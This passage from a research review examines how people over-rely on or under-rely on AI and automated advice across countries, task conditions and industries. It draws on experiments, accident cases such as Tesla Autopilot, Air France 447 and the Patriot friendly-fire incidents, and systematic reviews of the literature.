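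The samples therefore seem to have differed in skill at this kind of task before they received any advice. That could explain why the Turkish students were worse at telling true alarms from false ones, just as junior doctors do worse than senior ones when an AI errs on a hard image. Chien and colleagues attribute the pattern to Turkey's "honour" culture and recommend extra training for users there. The training might well help, but students anywhere with little computer experience might need it just as much.

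The two tasks together are also evidence against the idea that Taiwanese people defer to automation in general, because the Taiwanese students did not agree with the target finder more often than the Americans did. With that tool, they could inspect the picture behind an alert. The same students behaved differently from the Americans only when using the planner, which gave them nothing to inspect.

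### India and the OECD countries

Agrawal and colleagues compared 351 people from OECD countries with 302 from India in another drone simulation. Participants either rescued people or defended them against a terror attack. They had 30 seconds for each of eight decisions, four with advice from an AI system and four with advice from a human expert. In each decision, one option would save the most people on average and another offered the best chance of saving anyone. The advisers recommended these two options equally often.

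Participants from India and from OECD countries both followed AI and human advice at practically the same rate, with differences of no more than 1 percentage point (standard error 2 points). Their opinions of the advisers differed much more. Indian participants, unlike OECD participants, rated the human expert as slightly more capable than the AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, Indian participants rated the AI's responsibility for the outcome at 4.5 and OECD participants at 2.6.

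Agrawal and colleagues' regressions also make it possible to estimate how often each group followed advice in each scenario.

| Advice followed (estimated) | OECD | India |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 57% | 51% |
| Rescue | 51% | 55% |
| Average | 54% | 53% |

A study using only the defence scenario might have found that people in OECD countries rely more on advice, and one using only the rescue scenario might have found the opposite. The difference between scenarios could be chance for the Indian participants, but the two groups moved in opposite directions, and their changes differ by about 10 points, which is several times the standard error of that gap. (One passage in the paper reverses the direction for both groups, apparently because its graph shows how often people departed from the advice.)

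The similar averages are weaker evidence of similar reliance than they appear. Someone who ignored the adviser and always chose one of the two sensible options would match the advice about half the time. Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, and no comparison group worked without it, so the experiment cannot show whether both samples relied on the advice equally or both largely ignored it. It also cannot measure over-reliance, because neither sensible option was objectively right.

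### Chinese and German students

Schultze and Chen measured the influence of advice more directly. In their rainfall task, 149 German and 142 Chinese university students made 12 estimates from measurements printed on a sheet, then saw an adviser's estimates and could revise their own. The students knew that the adviser was a fictional "colleague" simulated by a computer to behave like an average participant. The advice was therefore somewhere between human and algorithmic, and the students risked losing only a bonus if their estimates were wrong.

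The average weight of advice was 0.44 among the Chinese students (standard deviation 0.17) and 0.37 among the Germans (standard deviation 0.15). If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Chinese student would give the advice more weight than a randomly chosen German about 62 per cent of the time. Country accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in how much weight students gave the advice.

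The Germans most often ignored the advice completely, while the Chinese students most often settled halfway between their own estimate and the adviser's.

Because all the measurements were equally precise, the best weight for the advice is the adviser's share of the total. This is one-half if the adviser and the student have three measurements each, and two-thirds if the adviser has six and the student three. The students knew how many measurements the adviser had, so the weight they gave the advice can be compared with this ideal.

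| | Ideal | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Change when the adviser had six measurements instead of three | +0.17 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Change when the student had six measurements instead of three | −0.17 | −0.04 | +0.02 |

The Chinese students came closer to the right amount of reliance overall, but the German students were better at adjusting their reliance to the quality of the information. The last Chinese figure could be due to chance. Reporting only the average weight given to advice would have hidden the German students' advantage.

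Schultze and Chen do not say with certainty what caused the difference, because they compared countries without measuring the students' values. The German students were also about five years older on average (24.6 compared with 19.4). Schultze and Chen cite a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues that found no significant relationship between a country's individualism and how much weight people there gave to advice. They respond that the studies in it used different tasks and incentives, which could hide a real effect. That is reasonable, but the main evidence for an effect of individualism is still a comparison of two countries.

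### What the nine-country aircraft experiment can tell

Horowitz and Kahn's data allow much more precise comparisons between countries, with about 4,400 rounds of aircraft identification with AI advice in each of nine countries. That should be enough to detect a difference of two or three percentage points between any two countries' switch rates.

Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know how AI background affects switching, so their regressions give each country its own baseline. The baseline absorbs all the differences between the countries' samples, including values, translation and the polling company. (One company ran the survey in the United States and Russia, and another in the other seven countries.) This is a sound way to study AI background, but it doesn't explain any differences in switching between countries.

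The main results table omits the nine baselines. The appendix to the June 2023 version covers AI background, accuracy, the wording of the trust questions and examples of the task, but it has no results by country either. It doesn't show, for example, whether Japanese participants changed their answers more often than French ones.

The regressions set an upper limit on how much country could matter. In the rounds with AI advice, all the predictors together, including the country baselines, explained 1.5 per cent of the variation in whether people switched answers, so country alone cannot have explained more. But single yes-or-no decisions vary a great deal by chance, so even a small percentage can correspond to a noticeable difference between countries. With about 23 per cent of answers changing overall, the limit still allows the nine national switch rates to have a standard deviation of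 about 5 percentage points.

Publishing the national rates would help, though switch rates alone would not show which country was most prone to over-reliance.

### Stated intentions and attitudes

Other cross-national studies measure what people think of AI or what they say they would do with its advice. The seven-country study of managers and cultural tightness used written scenarios, so it measured intentions. It included 172 managers, an average of about 25 per country. With groups of that size, two countries would have to differ by more than half a standard deviation for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, and the difference between Chinese and German students was smaller than that.

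The airline pilot surveys by Helmreich, Merritt and their colleagues were far larger but have a similar limitation. Pilots from countries with high power distance said they liked automation more, but pilots who like automation may still cross-check it carefully because airline procedures require them to.

Differences in attitude between countries can also reverse depending on the question. Agrawal and colleagues describe a survey by Homburg and Merkle in which Indians rated a pictured humanoid robot higher on trust, reliability and expertise than Americans and Germans did. In Agrawal and colleagues' own experiment, Indian participants rated the AI adviser as less capable than OECD participants did. Both results may be correct, since the robot and the adviser were different systems. Despite these differences in attitude, the Indian and OECD participants in the experiment matched the AI's advice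 about equally often.

A survey that ranks countries by trust in AI is therefore useful for judging where people will welcome or object to a new system, but it is weak evidence about where they will follow its incorrect advice.

### Differences between and within countries

In every experiment that allows an estimate, people from the same country differed from one another far more than the countries did.

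| Experiment | Behaviour | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Target finder (United States, Taiwan, Turkey) | Agreeing with an alert | 0.3% |
| Route planner, collision not marked (same countries) | Accepting a new route | about 8% |
| Rainfall (China, Germany) | Weight of advice | about 5% |
| Aircraft (nine countries) | Changing an answer after AI advice | at most 1.5% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the rainfall figure is based on people's averages, the aircraft figure is based on single decisions, and the two drone figures exclude variation explained by other conditions. Even for the largest figure, more than nine-tenths of the variation is within countries. Whether someone is Taiwanese or German is therefore a poor guide to how that person will respond to a given piece of advice.

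Differences between countries can still matter to an organisation that deploys the same system in many places, even if they explain only a small share of the variation. Taiwanese students accepted about twice as many unexplained routes as American and Turkish students did, which a manufacturer would want to know before selling the planner in all three countries. Marking the collision on the map removed most of the gap, so it would be easier to fix the display than to allow for users' nationality.

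The cause of the differences is still unknown. Chien and colleagues asked each student about Hofstede's dimensions, so they could have tested whether individual values explained who accepted the planner's routes, but neither of their analyses includes that test. Until someone runs it with samples matched on skill and experience, the Taiwanese result is evidence only of a difference between students at three universities, and culture is one of several possible reasons.

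## How the kind of work changes reliance

The Taiwanese students in the drone experiment relied more on the route planner than the Americans did, but not more on the target finder, so the task can matter as much as the person. Researchers often describe differences between tasks by domain, a field of work with its own tasks, training, rules and consequences of error. Each of these features could raise or lower reliance, so it helps to examine them separately before comparing aviation with healthcare.

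### What a check is worth

A person who receives advice can accept it at once or check it first. As a rough rule, checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error in time, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the verification cost, the time and effort a check takes. (The rule ignores right advice that people reject by mistake after checking.)

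Suppose advice is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, a check exposes 80 per cent of the errors, and each error is as bad as losing 100 minutes of work. It is then worth spending up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes on each check. If the advice is wrong in only 1 of every 200 cases, it is worth spending up to 24 seconds.

| Feature of the work | Place in the rule | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | A check may not fit in at all | People accept more advice unchecked |
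| High verification cost | Raises c | People accept more advice unchecked |
| Rare system errors | Lowers p | People accept more advice unchecked |
| Slow or missing feedback | Leaves p a guess | Reliance stays near where it began, too high or too low |
| Unequal costs of error | Makes L depend on what the advice recommends | People accept advice to take the safer action and check the rest |
| Responsibility | Changes how much of L the person expects to bear | People check more when they expect the blame |
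| Working in a crew | A colleague may catch the error anyway | Each person checks less |

A colleague's checking can greatly reduce the value of a second check. If the colleague independently catches 80 per cent of the errors, a check otherwise worth 4 minutes is worth only 48 seconds to the second person. Slow feedback matters because people need to see errors to learn how common they are. If advice is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases but only one error in ten comes to light, a user will learn of about one error in every 200 cases.

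Higher stakes raise L, so they should lead to more checking. But a tenfold rise in L only offsets a tenfold fall in p, and much safety-critical work combines grave consequences with very reliable systems and little time. The rule therefore doesn't predict that a pilot will check more than an office worker.

### An aid that failed on 12 events in 100

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when certain events occurred, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events. It failed on 12 of the 100 events, missing six and giving a wrong prompt on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

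The table gives the average number of events that students handled correctly. The published averages imply the figures for wrong prompts.

| Events | Number | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid prompted correctly | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid prompted wrongly | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

With the aid, students missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent without it. These are omission errors. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong prompts, which are commission errors. (Skitka's discussion puts accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 per cent, but the averages give 59.)

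The aid still helped overall. With it, students gave 11.2 more correct responses on ordinary events and 6.2 fewer on the events where it failed. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop being useful once it failed on about 20 per cent of events. Even the aid tested would do more harm than good if the errors it caused were, on average, more than 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. An airline might well consider a needless engine shutdown that much worse than a late radio call.

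The students followed the aid's wrong prompts even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Checking was also easy, because the gauges were on the same screen. It did require them to look away from the moving target, but students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, so skipping checks did not improve their tracking.

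Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before flying, the pilots were reminded that the aircraft had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely announced a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

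The pilots may have looked at the other indicators and discounted them, or they may never have looked. Skitka tested these explanations with a written scenario in which 70 students imagined that the flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a failure in the other. Skitka told them how reliable each source was. Across 18 versions of the scenario, the students showed no general preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people commit these errors because they don't look for other evidence.

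The conclusion fits the students with the joystick, who also had better evidence and often failed to use it. It may not fit the pilots as well, because choosing on paper between two stated reliabilities is unlike dealing with a fire alarm. A pilot may also see a normal gauge and still think it safer to act. But if the main cause is that people don't look at the evidence, putting it beside the advice should help more than telling them to trust the computer less.

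### A second person in the crew

Airlines, ships and control rooms often put two people on watch, partly so one can catch the other's mistakes. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs with the same kind of aid. The second member of each pair helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than people working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong prompts, or 54 per cent. If both members of a pair had checked independently and either could have stopped a wrong action, the pair would have followed about 29 per cent (0.54 × 0.54), or 1.8 prompts. With 48 pairs, the experiment would very probably have detected a drop that large, but it could have missed a drop of half a prompt.

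One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share a task. Another is that the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic. The pairs were also students who had never worked as a crew, whereas airlines train pilots to divide up tasks and challenge each other. NASA also found automation bias in a simulation with two-pilot crews, but no pilots flew alone for comparison, so the results can't show how much the second pilot helped.

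The same experiment tested three kinds of instruction. Students told they could check the aid followed 3.84 wrong prompts on average, and those told they must check it followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who were also taught about errors of omission and commission followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt made no difference, and none of the instructions reduced omission errors.

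This is a better result than Puppart and Aru got with schoolchildren and ChatGPT, perhaps because a student here who doubted the aid could check a gauge that was always right. A warning is probably more useful when people can act on it quickly and reliably.

### Time pressure

Most researchers expect people to rely more on AI when they have less time. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), for example, starts from this hypothesis and describes a defence simulation that gives people either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. But not all experiments on time pressure find greater reliance.

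The tumour-cell estimates described at the start fit the expectation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which apparently analyses the same 560 aided decisions, reports that pathologists made half of them under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average reliance was 0.55 with time pressure and 0.49 without it. Their confidence barely changed, at 3.63 out of 5 with time pressure and 3.65 without it. The reliance averages combine right and wrong advice, so the increase does not by itself show a rise in over-reliance.

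In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both fell under time pressure. The paper describes this as relying more on the AI, but greater reliance alone would have raised relative AI reliance. The drop in both measures suggests that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

The timing of advice also affects reliance. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) tested online participants on logic puzzles, showing them the AI's advice from the start, after a first answer, or in a mixture of the two. Without time pressure, accuracy was similar in all three arrangements, but people who saw the advice from the start were quicker and over-relied more. With time pressure, people in both the advice-first and mixed arrangements were quicker and over-relied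 more than those who answered first, and the mixed arrangement had the lowest accuracy.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people followed AI suggestions more often when they had longer to make their final decision, which seems to contradict the usual hypothesis. The effect of how long they had to first look at the problem depended on the task. People also tended to keep their first answers.

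Hurried people may stay with whatever answer they already have, which would make these results easier to reconcile. Less time leads to more reliance when the AI's advice is on the screen from the start, as it was for the pathologists, but people who have already given their own answer need time to change it. This explanation does not account for why people in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* abandoned more right answers under time pressure, and none of the four experiments tested it directly. It suggests that asking for a first answer in an emergency could make people reject good advice as well as bad.

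### Who answers for the decision

Many rules for automated systems make a person responsible for the outcome, on the theory that someone who expects to be blamed will check more carefully. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this theory with airline pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

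The second result can't show that a sense of responsibility causes people to check, because conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. Similarly, Skitka's students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.66). But they reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

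Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a randomised trial published in July 2026, tested how the division of responsibility between clinicians and an AI's developers affects diagnostic quality. The trial gave 96 licensed physicians ten written cases from China's medical licensing examination. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw one from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) with its reasons, and could revise their own if the two differed. They were split into four groups of 24, which differed in what they read about how responsibility was divided.

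| Responsibility | Right final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no division stated | 59.2% | |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equally shared | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| "Dynamic", with a cue when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, as with the pilots. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally may have led physicians to leave part of the work to the AI, though they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

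Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups, the two that shared responsibility in some form, made first diagnoses that were about equally accurate. They also changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. Yet the dynamic group's final diagnoses were 22 points more accurate than the equal group's. The cue therefore seems to have helped physicians choose which diagnoses to change, rather than led them to change more.

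Two weaknesses in the trial make this less certain. The cue both reminded physicians of their responsibility and interrupted them at the moment of disagreement, so a neutral message asking them to look again might have worked as well. The result for equal responsibility is also puzzling. A recent ChatGPT model is probably right on most licensing-examination cases, so physicians who changed their answers more often should have become more accurate. Separate results for right and wrong advice would help explain this, but Liu and Wu do not report them.

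Their confidence figures are even harder to interpret. They define calibration as the gap between a physician's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and correctness, scored as 0 or 1. The dynamic group's average gap was 0.04. If the researchers calculated the gap for each case and then averaged, physicians would need to be almost certain of nearly every right answer and have almost no confidence in nearly every wrong one. The researchers may instead have compared average confidence with average correctness, in which case the figure is little evidence of whether physicians knew which answers were wrong.

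Nobody in the trial risked a lawsuit or harmed a patient. In a hospital, full liability could affect doctors more than a sentence on a screen does. It could make them rely on the AI either more or less, since they may be liable for overriding it as well as for following it.

### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

The available tests give little support to the idea that danger makes people careful. If it does, experiments with students and small bonuses will exaggerate how much people over-rely on AI in real work.

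In the most direct test of higher stakes, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants who stood to lose pay spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice. Despite the extra time, their reliance on the advice was slightly worse and their accuracy was lower. The sums and the task were far removed from a medical emergency, so the result may not hold where an error could kill someone.

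Skitka varied the imagined stakes in three scenarios. In the failing-engine scenario, the distance to the nearest airport did not affect which source students followed. In another, 69 students imagined a warning of engine trouble in their car. They tended to stop if they were in a safe neighbourhood, even when the source of the warning was less reliable than the source that reported no problem. This tendency disappeared when they would have had to stop in a dangerous area.

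The third scenario put 61 students in charge of a nuclear power plant. Either the computer or the gauges showed that the reactor was overheating, while the other showed no problem. The students chose an emergency shutdown about 68 per cent of the time when the computer showed overheating and 69 per cent when the gauges did. They were more inclined to shut the reactor down when a mistake could release radioactivity.

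Skitka calls this an action bias and treats it as a departure from rational choice, but it can be rational when failing to act on a real fault is worse than acting on a false alarm. Suppose a computer that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates overheating, and gauges that are right 90 per cent of the time do not. If their errors are independent and the prior chance of overheating was 50 per cent, the chance that the reactor is overheating is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31 per cent. A shutdown is the better choice if leaving an overheating reactor running is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Overheating is much rarer than that in a real plant, so the ratio would have to be higher to justify a shutdown.

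The stakes changed which mistake the students preferred to risk. The scenarios can't show whether stakes make people look harder for evidence, because the students were given all of it. The nuclear scenario is also a poor guide to control rooms, because its participants were students answering on paper, without operator training, procedures or a crew.

The stakes of a task may affect people's stated trust in AI more than their reliance on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, including an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues. In that experiment, higher risk lowered people's trust in AI compared with their trust in human advisers, but their reliance shifted less than their stated trust. Six studies are a small basis for a general claim, and only some of them measured behaviour.

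None of these experiments exposed anyone to real danger, since that would be unethical. Real accidents show that people don't always stay alert when lives are at stake. But accident records leave out the many times a careful operator prevented an accident, so they can't show whether danger makes people more careful on average.

### Air traffic control and advice with several right answers

An air traffic controller can separate two aircraft on converging paths by turning either one or changing its altitude. Several solutions may be equally safe, and controllers develop their own preferences. To study how this affects reliance, Westin, Borst and Hilburn recorded controllers' solutions to simulated conflicts and later presented the same solutions to them as a computer's advice. The controllers rejected some of their own solutions.

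Algorithm aversion is one explanation for these rejections, because the advice matched the controller's own judgment and only its apparent source differed. Inconsistency is another. A controller who would solve the same conflict differently one time in five would reject some copies of her earlier solutions even if she had no aversion to computers. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how often controllers repeat a solution without advice, and how often they reject their own solutions when these appear to come from a colleague.

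The usual measures of under-reliance also fit this work badly because they count every rejection of correct advice. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis usually ends up with a wrong one, but a controller who rejects a safe route and chooses another safe route loses a few seconds at most. These measures would make controllers look worse at using AI than doctors, even if no aircraft came close to another. The safety and efficiency of the final solution would be a better measure for such tasks.

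### Systems that do the work themselves

Much of the older research concerns continuous automation, such as an autopilot or a self-steering car, which carries out a task while a person watches. Relying on it means leaving it in control and paying less attention, rather than accepting advice. The usual error is an omission, in which the person fails to step in because nothing prompts them to.

The kind of work changes how much effort checking takes. A doctor checks the AI once per case, but a driver has to check it every second. If a car needs help once in 50 hours of driving, its driver has to watch for 180,000 seconds to catch one failure. As the car becomes more reliable, the driver has to watch for longer between failures.

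The most familiar example is partial automation in cars, where the car can steer and adjust its speed but the driver must keep watching and remains responsible. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the record of Tesla's Autopilot, one such system. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The driver in that crash had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

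The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and judged that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for inattentive drivers. The regulator opened an investigation into the update four months later.

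These drivers were risking their own lives and could easily check Autopilot by watching the road, but neither was enough to keep them attentive. The figures are not enough to calculate a rate of over-reliance, which would require knowing how many hours people drove with Autopilot on, how often it failed and how often an attentive driver took over in time.

Drivers also differ from pilots in their training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that a driver may learn about a new feature from the notes to a software update, without being tested on it. They also cite a study in which people who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that were possibly less capable. A driver who changes cars could therefore rely on a capability the new car lacks.

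Trained operators can still struggle when a system hands control back to them. In 2009 ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. A stall warning sounded, but it was one of many alerts. Some analysts argued that dependence on automation had eroded the pilots' skills. In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, new stabilizing software activated when it should not have. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change well. US investigators found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis.

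A well-known example of pure omission in shipping is the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable of its satellite navigation antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the system had since been estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The display looked normal, and the officers did not notice the error. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the grounding partly on the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge. The case resembles Skitka's unannounced events, but a single accident can't show how often officers would miss such a fault.

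### Patriot, Aegis and the rules of the organisation

Air defence combines most of the features that should increase unchecked reliance. Crews may have only seconds to act, they can't easily inspect a distant aircraft, and real attacks are rare. A crew can make a grave error either way, by shooting down a friendly aircraft or by letting a missile through.

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help identify them, and can fire without human input while a person is ready to stop the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare these similar systems to study how an organisation affects reliance. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics described its training as rote drills. Navy training for Aegis gave more of the identification work to sailors and warned them that equipment might be faulty.

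During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the wrong target. These operators had formal control over the decision but did not check the target independently. A crew that has learned to respond quickly and has very little time may treat confirmation as one more step in firing.

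In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which used the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present this as an error of trusting human judgment over the system. But the crew may not have rejected the system's information. They apparently failed to recognise what it meant, which could happen under stress even to a crew that trusted the system completely.

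The two cases make it plausible that rules and training affect reliance, but they are weak evidence of how much. The incidents happened 15 years apart, in different services facing different threats. The Army and the Navy also both used their systems for decades. A proper comparison would train similar crews under each policy and then test them on the same simulated targets.

Surveys can't replace such a test. Paul Lushenko has asked US officers how much they trust AI-enabled weapons in situations he described, which measures their attitudes towards the weapons, not how they respond to the weapons' advice. The West Point comparison recorded decisions, but its cadets identified aircraft in pictures, without a crew or a commander's orders.

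### Which older findings apply to AI advice

Many AI systems in medicine give one-off advice on a case, so a finding about automation applies to them only if the relevant features of the work are the same. The basic result on commission errors carries over, because clinicians using AI have followed wrong advice when they could have found better evidence, as people did in the cockpit experiments.

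The cockpit error rates do not apply to work such as radiology. Skitka's students could settle any doubt by looking at a gauge that was always right, but a radiologist who doubts an AI has to interpret the same difficult image herself. She may check carefully and still accept the wrong advice, so a display that only encourages checking could help her less than it would help a pilot. The researchers also placed the aid's failures among routine events, while an AI system's errors may fall on hard cases, where the user's own judgment is weakest.

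The concept of omission errors also applies to AI that searches for and marks problems, such as the mammography tool that left cancers unmarked. It applies less directly to a chatbot that a doctor opens only when she wants an opinion, because she doesn't take the absence of a warning as a sign that the patient is well. But once she has asked, she may overlook a diagnosis that the chatbot leaves out.

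The finding on crews matters for hospitals that use a second reader as a safeguard. Skitka's pairs watched the same screen and got the same alerts from the same aid. Two radiologists who start from an AI's marks are in a similar position. A second reader is more likely to catch the AI's errors if she reads the image before seeing the AI's output, though this takes longer.

Research on lost attention and sudden handovers is least relevant to systems that give one answer and stop, but becomes more relevant as AI agents carry out long tasks under human supervision. Someone who watches an agent for hours and steps in only when something looks wrong is working more like a driver than like a doctor weighing a second opinion. The amount of advice that person accepts is a poor measure of reliance, so researchers would need to measure how often they check on the agent and how many failures they catch.

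## Which countries and industries have been studied

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation, but most of the recent evidence on AI advice comes from healthcare. Healthcare's share looks larger or smaller depending partly on which studies a reviewer includes.

### Seventeen healthcare studies out of 24

Bach and colleagues searched four databases for studies of people using AI in safety-critical industries, published between January 2011 and April 2023. They kept 24 of 640 articles. Half of these came from the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's population. The table gives the total sample size for each industry.

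| Industry | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 17 (71%) | 364 |
| Driving | 3 | 59 |
| Construction | 2 | 167 |
| Nuclear energy | 1 | 10 |
| Space | 1 | 40 |

An earlier version of the review, with 13 articles, gives an idea of where the other half came from. Four of the 13 were from the United States, three from China, two from Germany, and one each from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The remaining article covered several countries. No single-country study came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

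Most of the 24 studies were small, and half had 14 participants or fewer. The industry labels are also imprecise. The space study measured the workload of 40 people operating small indoor drones, and five of the 17 healthcare studies included patients or other people without clinical jobs.

Few of the 24 studies measured anything close to reliance. One of these few recorded how often 25 drivers used an automated system instead of driving manually. Another compared how 17 hospital staff ranked surgical risk with how the AI ranked it.

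Bach and colleagues graded each of the 24 systems on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in everyday use). None reached 9. Four reached 8, including a calculator for blood transfusions. Sixteen were at 3 or 4, meaning a proof of concept or a prototype tested in a laboratory. These grades cover research up to April 2023. Hospitals and clinics have since tested AI advice on real patients.

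The review contains no aviation studies, possibly in part because of its search terms. An article had to mention "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so the search would have missed a study of pilots that called its system "automation" or a "decision aid". Bach and colleagues suggest that healthcare dominates because staff shortages, ageing populations and rising costs make its need for AI more urgent. That may be true, but a search that misses much of the aviation research can't show how much this urgency matters.

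### How the rules for choosing studies change the picture

Two newer reviews differ widely in their share of healthcare studies. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) covers 35 experiments, 11 of which concerned healthcare. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies, all with healthcare professionals.

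| | Bach and colleagues | Romeo and Conti | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | January 2011 to April 2023 | January 2015 to April 2025 | June 2013 to May 2025 |
| Subject | Use of AI in a safety-critical industry | Automation bias or over-reliance | Factors that affect clinicians' use of AI |
| Main restriction | Participants had to be intended users of the system | Experiments in journals, no conference papers | At least 30 participants |
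| Studies kept | 24 | 35 | 45 |
| Share on healthcare | 71% | 31% | 100% |

Romeo and Conti did not limit their search to safety-critical industries, so the drop from 71 to 31 per cent does not show that researchers have lost interest in healthcare. The wider search also found experiments on finance (three), public administration (three) and human resources (two). They list five on national security. They count two studies of mental healthcare separately, and including them would raise healthcare's share to 37 per cent.

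National security is probably the largest field when counted by participants instead of studies. Romeo and Conti's 35 experiments had 19,774 participants, and the 9,016 in one of them, Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, would make up about 46 per cent of the total. Most of the healthcare experiments were far smaller, such as the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists. However, the participants in the aircraft experiment were members of the public, and industry labels often describe the subject of the task rather than the participants' jobs.

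Jackson and colleagues' minimum of 30 participants has an equally strong effect. It excluded 222 studies, almost five times as many as they kept. They set the minimum because a handful of people is a poor basis for conclusions about clinicians in general. The mammography experiment had 27 radiologists, three too few. Of the 12 healthcare studies in Bach and colleagues' review that had only clinicians as participants, just one had at least 30.

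The 45 studies also cover a narrow part of medicine. Diagnosis was the task in 36, and 29 used images or video. Doctors took part in nearly all 45 studies, but only three included nurses. The professions that Jackson and colleagues list do not include community health workers or clinical officers. Clinical officers are clinicians without a medical degree who provide much of the primary care in some African countries. Only two of the studies took place in real clinics, and only one followed how clinicians' use of AI changed over time.

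Even these studies measured clinicians' performance with AI (33 studies) more often than their reliance on it, meaning what they did with its advice (18 studies). Only two reported how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice as a measure of over-reliance. That was the most common measure in Romeo and Conti's review, which is expected because the review searched for studies of automation bias.

Including studies from outside healthcare also affects a review's conclusions. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts. Participants were more inclined to act on an algorithm's low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the teacher had a Dutch one. They followed the advice selectively, when it fitted a stereotype. A radiologist looking at an anonymous scan has less opportunity to show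 this pattern, so a review limited to medical images could easily miss it.

### Evidence from outside the United States and China

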